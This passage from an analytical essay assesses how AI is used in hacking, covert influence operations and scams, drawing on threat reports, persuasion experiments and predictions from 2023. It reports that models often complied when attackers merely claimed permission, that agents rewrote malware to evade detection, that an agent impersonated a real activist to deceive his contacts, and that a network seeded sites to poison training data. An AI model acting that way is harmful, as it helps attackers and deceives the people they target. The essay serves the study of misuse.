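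A year after that detection, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described many more cases. In most of the hacking operations, AI agents, which carry out long series of steps on their own, executed or coordinated the attack. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. Over a month, one French-speaking activist using only stolen access keys pursued 42 targets among European political parties, media and related organisations, and broke into at least 14. A Russian espionage group had agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until the products could not detect it.

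Anthropic picked its most notable cases, so they are a poor guide to typical misuse. The prompt logs that AI tools leave on hackers' computers are a less selective source. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analysed logs recovered by Talos, Cisco's security research group, and found very uneven results. One operator used AI to turn published research into an automated system for stealing credentials. Its target list had 9,180 entries, and the recovered output contained information from 54 of them. Another operator had a model try about 1.9 million passwords without a successful login. A third knew a lot about bulk email but little about programming. AI built him an entire mailing platform, then spent much of its time fixing problems that its earlier changes had caused.

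The logs also cast doubt on the models' safeguards, because the models often complied when a user merely claimed to have permission. OpenAI had written in October 2025 that its models consistently refused outright malicious requests. That could still be true, since a false claim of permission makes a malicious request look legitimate.

Biasini concluded that a hacker's existing skill largely determines what AI can do for him. Anthropic, by contrast, argued that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, and in a study of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity, it also questioned whether technical sophistication is a good measure of risk. Yet some of Anthropic's most striking cases fit Biasini's conclusion better. One espionage group, probably based in the Chinese city of Changsha, included two computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company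 and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Such people lacked a large team, but AI agents could do much of a team's work.

OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the "High" level of cyber capability. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released that September, as its first model to reach the higher "Critical" level. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

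This rating describes what Astra can do with the right tools and access. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before the release, so the rating is not evidence that criminals are getting such help from ChatGPT. But it means that findings about hackers who used GPT-4o do not show what hackers could do with Astra if they got past those safeguards.

"Faster, not new" is therefore true of hacking only in a weak sense. Anthropic's 2026 cases mostly involved familiar methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords, and none depended on an entirely novel technique. But the Changsha group used Claude to search for flaws in a major security product and found several that were previously unknown. Unpublished flaws can't be looked up in public sources, so this case fails the test that OpenAI applied in 2024 and 2025. Speed also matters more than the slogan implies. Some of the break-ins took only two or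 three hours, and individual operators handled dozens of victims at once, which would previously have required a team.

### Why influence operations may be different

A hacking agent can often tell within seconds whether an attack has worked, and keep adjusting it until it does. An influence operation has no equally clear way to tell whether it has persuaded anyone, and readers have limited time however many posts it produces. In "Fish Food", a Russia-linked operation that OpenAI reported in February 2026, some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI thought the popularity of the accounts that posted them was probably a main reason for the difference.

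"Sponsored Discontent", the Chinese operation that placed articles in Latin American outlets, seems to have paid for some of the placements. One article carried a "sponsored" label, and the operators used ChatGPT to translate references to a news organisation's receipts. OpenAI rated the operation Category Four in February 2025 because the news sites had a wide readership, so the high ratings of October 2026 were not OpenAI's first.

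Scams fall somewhere between propaganda and hacking. A scammer has to persuade only one person at a time, and learns fairly soon from whether the target pays if the scam has worked. Scams are therefore more likely than propaganda to be automated in the way hacking now is, and the people behind "Date Bait" were already using a chatbot for part of the conversation.

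## Earlier fears of AI disinformation and the independent evidence

Fears that AI would transform propaganda are older than ChatGPT. In October 2021, OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and a Georgetown University research centre invited 30 experts to a workshop on what language models might do for influence operations. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) built on that workshop. Two of its six authors were affiliated with OpenAI, so the company contributed to predictions that it later published evidence about in its threat reports.

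### The predictions, the warnings and the sceptics

Goldstein and colleagues thought that cheaper text would attract more propagandists and favour firms that produce propaganda for hire. They expected bigger campaigns, cheaper use of familiar tactics, and new tactics such as chatbots that try to persuade people one at a time. They also expected messages to become more persuasive, particularly where the propagandists did not know their targets' language or culture well. Campaigns would be harder to detect, because investigators often catch them by spotting the same text posted by many accounts.

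The prediction about cost came with a calculation. Suppose an operator earns *w* an hour and writes *L_h* posts in that time, so each post costs *w/L_h*. With a model, the operator only reviews posts, at a rate of *L_r* an hour. If a fraction *p* of the model's posts are usable, the operator has to review 1/*p* posts to get a usable one, which costs *w/(p × L_r)*, plus the often negligible cost of running the model. Ignoring that extra cost, the model is cheaper whenever *L_r/L_h* > 1/*p*. For example, if one post in five is usable, the model saves money as long as reading five posts takes less time than writing one.

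Labour had limited how much content influence operations could produce. At the height of Russia's operation around the 2016 American election, a team of 400 at the Internet Research Agency produced almost 1,000 pieces of content a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*.

Public warnings went further than the 2023 predictions. Axios' *How AI will turbocharge misinformation* (2023) described a "near-certain rise in misinformation" and cited estimates that AI could soon account for 99% or more of all information on the internet. In 2024, a year of many major elections, the World Economic Forum called manipulated and false information the greatest short-term threat to the world and highlighted AI's role, according to *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*.

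Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, thought fears of AI disinformation were overblown. They argued that false stories were already free and abundant, yet the average internet user read very few. A small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, read most of them. More supply would matter only if these people could not already find what they wanted. Generative AI also doesn't give people more time to read, and distributing misinformation costs more than producing it. Simon and Altay later made a similar case about elections in *Generative AI and elections*.

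Both sides could be right about quantity, since propagandists can write far more without anyone reading it. The sceptics' argument is weaker against operations that need only a small audience, such as "Bogus Bylines", whose Iranian operators had to convince only a few editors. Simon, Altay and Mercier also relied mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies, and they set aside as speculative the idea that chatbots might befriend people and then feed them misinformation.

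### Persuasion experiments

For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took six articles from covert campaigns that originated in Russia or Iran and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write new articles on the same topics. They surveyed 8,221 Americans in December 2021. Among respondents who had not read an article on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the propagandists' main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. When the researchers improved the prompts and chose the best of three articles on each topic, 52.7% of those who read GPT-3's version agreed, more than for the original propaganda.

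The original propaganda was a low standard for comparison, since only 38.7% of respondents found it trustworthy. Some of the claims were also obscure, such as one that Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall, and people may readily accept a claim about something they have never considered.

Conversation seems to persuade people more than articles do. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, and measured their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points, or 41%, further than a 200-word message from the same model. This implies that the conversation moved opinions by about 10 points and the message by about 7. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

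Personalising arguments, a common fear in 2023, increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average. Telling the models to give facts and evidence increased it more, although the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The researchers also made a small open-source model about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, and an operator could run a model like that privately.

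Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. On political issues, AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, 5.6 points further than the top performers in a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions. Among people who initially opposed the view they heard, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

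The AI's advantage over the debaters came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and started in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had been practising against it. This matters for covert operations because a fake account that instantly produces 300 well-informed words will not fool many people for long. Still, an operator whose fake accounts could all argue as well as a champion debater would be far more capable than most troll farms.

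None of these experiments tested whether an operation could get anyone's attention, which most of OpenAI's influence cases failed to do. The researchers recruited people and put the message in front of them. Hackenburg and Tappin's participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but stayed for seven on average, so people may well keep talking once they have started, though a stranger online has no reason to start. If an operation drew one voter in a thousand into a conversation and moved each of them by 10 points, average opinion across the electorate would shift by a hundredth of a point, and more than half of that would probably fade within a month. Real voters also hear from the other side.

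### A Russian site before and after it adopted AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the same operation with and without AI, which OpenAI's reports do not do. The operation was Russian and ran DC Weekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 its operators copied articles almost word for word, largely from the Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and the Russian broadcaster RT. From 20 September they used an AI model to rewrite articles, many from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the switch because the operators carelessly published some of the model's notes, including one that named OpenAI's GPT-3.

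After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before AI, and on a wider range of topics. The researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the switch. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The AI-written articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant.

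So the operators published much more without a measurable loss of quality. It is less clear how AI helped them. Copying an article takes almost no effort, so easier writing can't explain much of the increase. The operators also used AI to score articles, probably to help choose which to use, and rewriting let them add the slant they wanted to mainstream reports. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that something else about the operation may have changed at the same time.

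They did not measure how many people read the AI-written articles, but the site helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated that story on social media. Under the Breakout Scale's definitions, that would qualify for Category Five, the rating OpenAI gave "Dark Clark" almost three years later. But the yacht story was one of the operation's carefully crafted inventions, and the rewritten news probably served mainly to make the site look real.

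Evidence from outside the West is thinner. Daepp and eight co-authors (2025) interviewed fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan. In India they interviewed people in similar roles, as well as influencers, political consultants and advertisers who make AI-generated content. They concluded that deception was neither the main reason for using AI nor the main source of its impact. They also thought the word "deepfakes" had too much influence on what fact-checkers and officials expected.

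### What Meta and Anthropic saw

Meta can see what happens to propaganda after operators post it. It called Doppelganger, a Russian operation in OpenAI's first influence report, the largest and most persistent Russian operation it had seen since 2017. But according to CyberScoop, Meta's analysts had not seen real users do much to amplify a set of Doppelganger's fake news outlets that had experimented with AI. That finding covers only Meta's platforms.

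Anthropic, like OpenAI, sees the content being produced. Of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report, it put one in Category Four, three in Category Three, three in Category Two and one in Category One, and left one unrated. The Category Three ratings look too high. Anthropic gave one to an operation in Bangladesh because matching videos had appeared on several channels and platforms, though it found no evidence that they had reached anyone beyond those accounts. OpenAI would probably have put that operation in Category Two.

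In the Category Four operation, a Russian speaker in the Central African Republic used Claude to produce pro-Russian and anti-French material for Radio Lengo Songo, which the Wagner Group had created in 2017. Claude helped fill airtime on a station that already had listeners. Anthropic found the same pattern across its cases, where operations that could use state media had the widest reach and most others got little or no genuine engagement.

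Anthropic closed several of the operations before they had time to build an audience, so their low reach may partly reflect quick detection. Although that low reach seems to support the sceptics, it doesn't show how many people similar operations would reach if they went undetected.

### How the 2023 predictions have fared

| Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|
| More, and more varied, propagandists | Plausible, but nobody has a count |
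| Firms for hire matter more | Many cases, but the trend began before AI |
| Larger campaigns | True of output, rarely of audiences |
| Familiar tactics get cheaper | Borne out |
| New tactics, such as one-on-one chatbots | First cases |
| More persuasive messages | True in experiments, unproven in real campaigns |
| Harder to detect | Mixed |

The prediction about cost has been the most accurate. Almost every operation that OpenAI describes used its models to save labour on writing, translation, code or office work. Some operators saved even more labour than Goldstein and colleagues had allowed for. The researchers' formula assumes that somebody reviews each post, but these operators published chatbot refusal messages, evidently without reading them.

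In one case Anthropic reported, a French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, sometimes rewriting the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences. In another, one person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories. Before language models, that person would have needed helpers or much more time. The French agency, a Turkish technology company and the probably commercial operators of "Bogus Bylines" all fit the prediction about firms for hire, but Goldstein and colleagues noted in 2023 that political actors were already turning to such firms.

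There is less evidence that better writing has made influence operations more effective. DC Weekly's AI-written articles were no more persuasive than the human-written ones its operators had stolen before. The Iranian articles are the strongest support for the prediction, but nobody measured whether they changed anyone's mind.

In 2023, Goldstein and colleagues argued that propagandists could avoid two risks by having a model write their articles. Russian military intelligence had once used fake journalists to get articles into real outlets, and an editor became suspicious when they plagiarised each other. Operators linked to the Internet Research Agency then hired real freelancers, who began to investigate their employers. "Bogus Bylines" operated much as Goldstein and colleagues had imagined. But in 2026 the International Burke Institute was still copying other people's papers and "Dark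 Clark" was still hiring real researchers, although both had access to ChatGPT. Perhaps their operators thought that human work was still more convincing.

Varied wording removes one clue that helps investigators detect operations, but operators keep leaving others. The French agency's sites were exposed when they published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Operators who use a commercial chatbot also leave a record of their requests with the company that runs it. These clues don't show how many operations have escaped notice.

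One-on-one persuasion took longest to appear. Anthropic found that people working for an exiled Iranian opposition movement had an AI agent run a copy of a real activist's Telegram account. The agent studied about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style and then held political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. The operators also sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. Because the contacts already trusted the activist, the operators did not have to attract the attention of strangers. Anthropic could not establish how well the impersonation worked, and put the whole operation in Category Two.

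### Swarms and unseen successes

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that past operations are a poor guide to future ones. They define a swarm as a group of AI agents that keep stable identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their wording, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. One operator could run thousands of such personas. The agents could map online communities, join the vulnerable ones, and run millions of small experiments to see which messages worked.

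Schroeder and colleagues cite the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation as an example of the limits swarms might overcome. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues blame this partly on the cost and slowness of human staff. The example supports the sceptics at least as well, since the agency had plenty of content and still reached few people. A swarm would do better only if its agents found new audiences.

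Mass-produced content could influence people in two ways. First, a community full of AI agents could create a false impression of agreement, and people judge what to think partly by what others seem to think. Repetition also makes claims seem truer, so volume can have some effect even when readers' time is limited. Second, content can be written for AI models to train on. The pro-Russian "Pravda" network duplicates articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies will collect the text as training data. Chatbots could then repeat the claims to users who had never heard of the network.

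Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and no operation in OpenAI's or Anthropic's reports is yet a full swarm. The Iranian exiles came fairly close, with agents that had lasting memories and could keep producing content without a person directing each session, but a committee still approved material. In Malaysia, operators used a platform built with Claude to run about a thousand fake X accounts, but Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign had spread to real communities.

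People who remain worried can also reply that the known operators were clumsy, and that a successful operation might never appear in a threat report. This is a fair objection to treating the low ratings of 2024 and 2025 as reassurance, but on its own it could be used to dismiss any amount of contrary evidence. It is also more convincing for private conversations than for public campaigns. A public campaign that influenced many people would leave traces in platform data, and researchers could look for them as they did on Twitter after 2016, by checking who saw the posts and whether their opinions changed. Outsiders would find much less evidence of private conversations, and the experiments suggest that AI persuades best in conversation.
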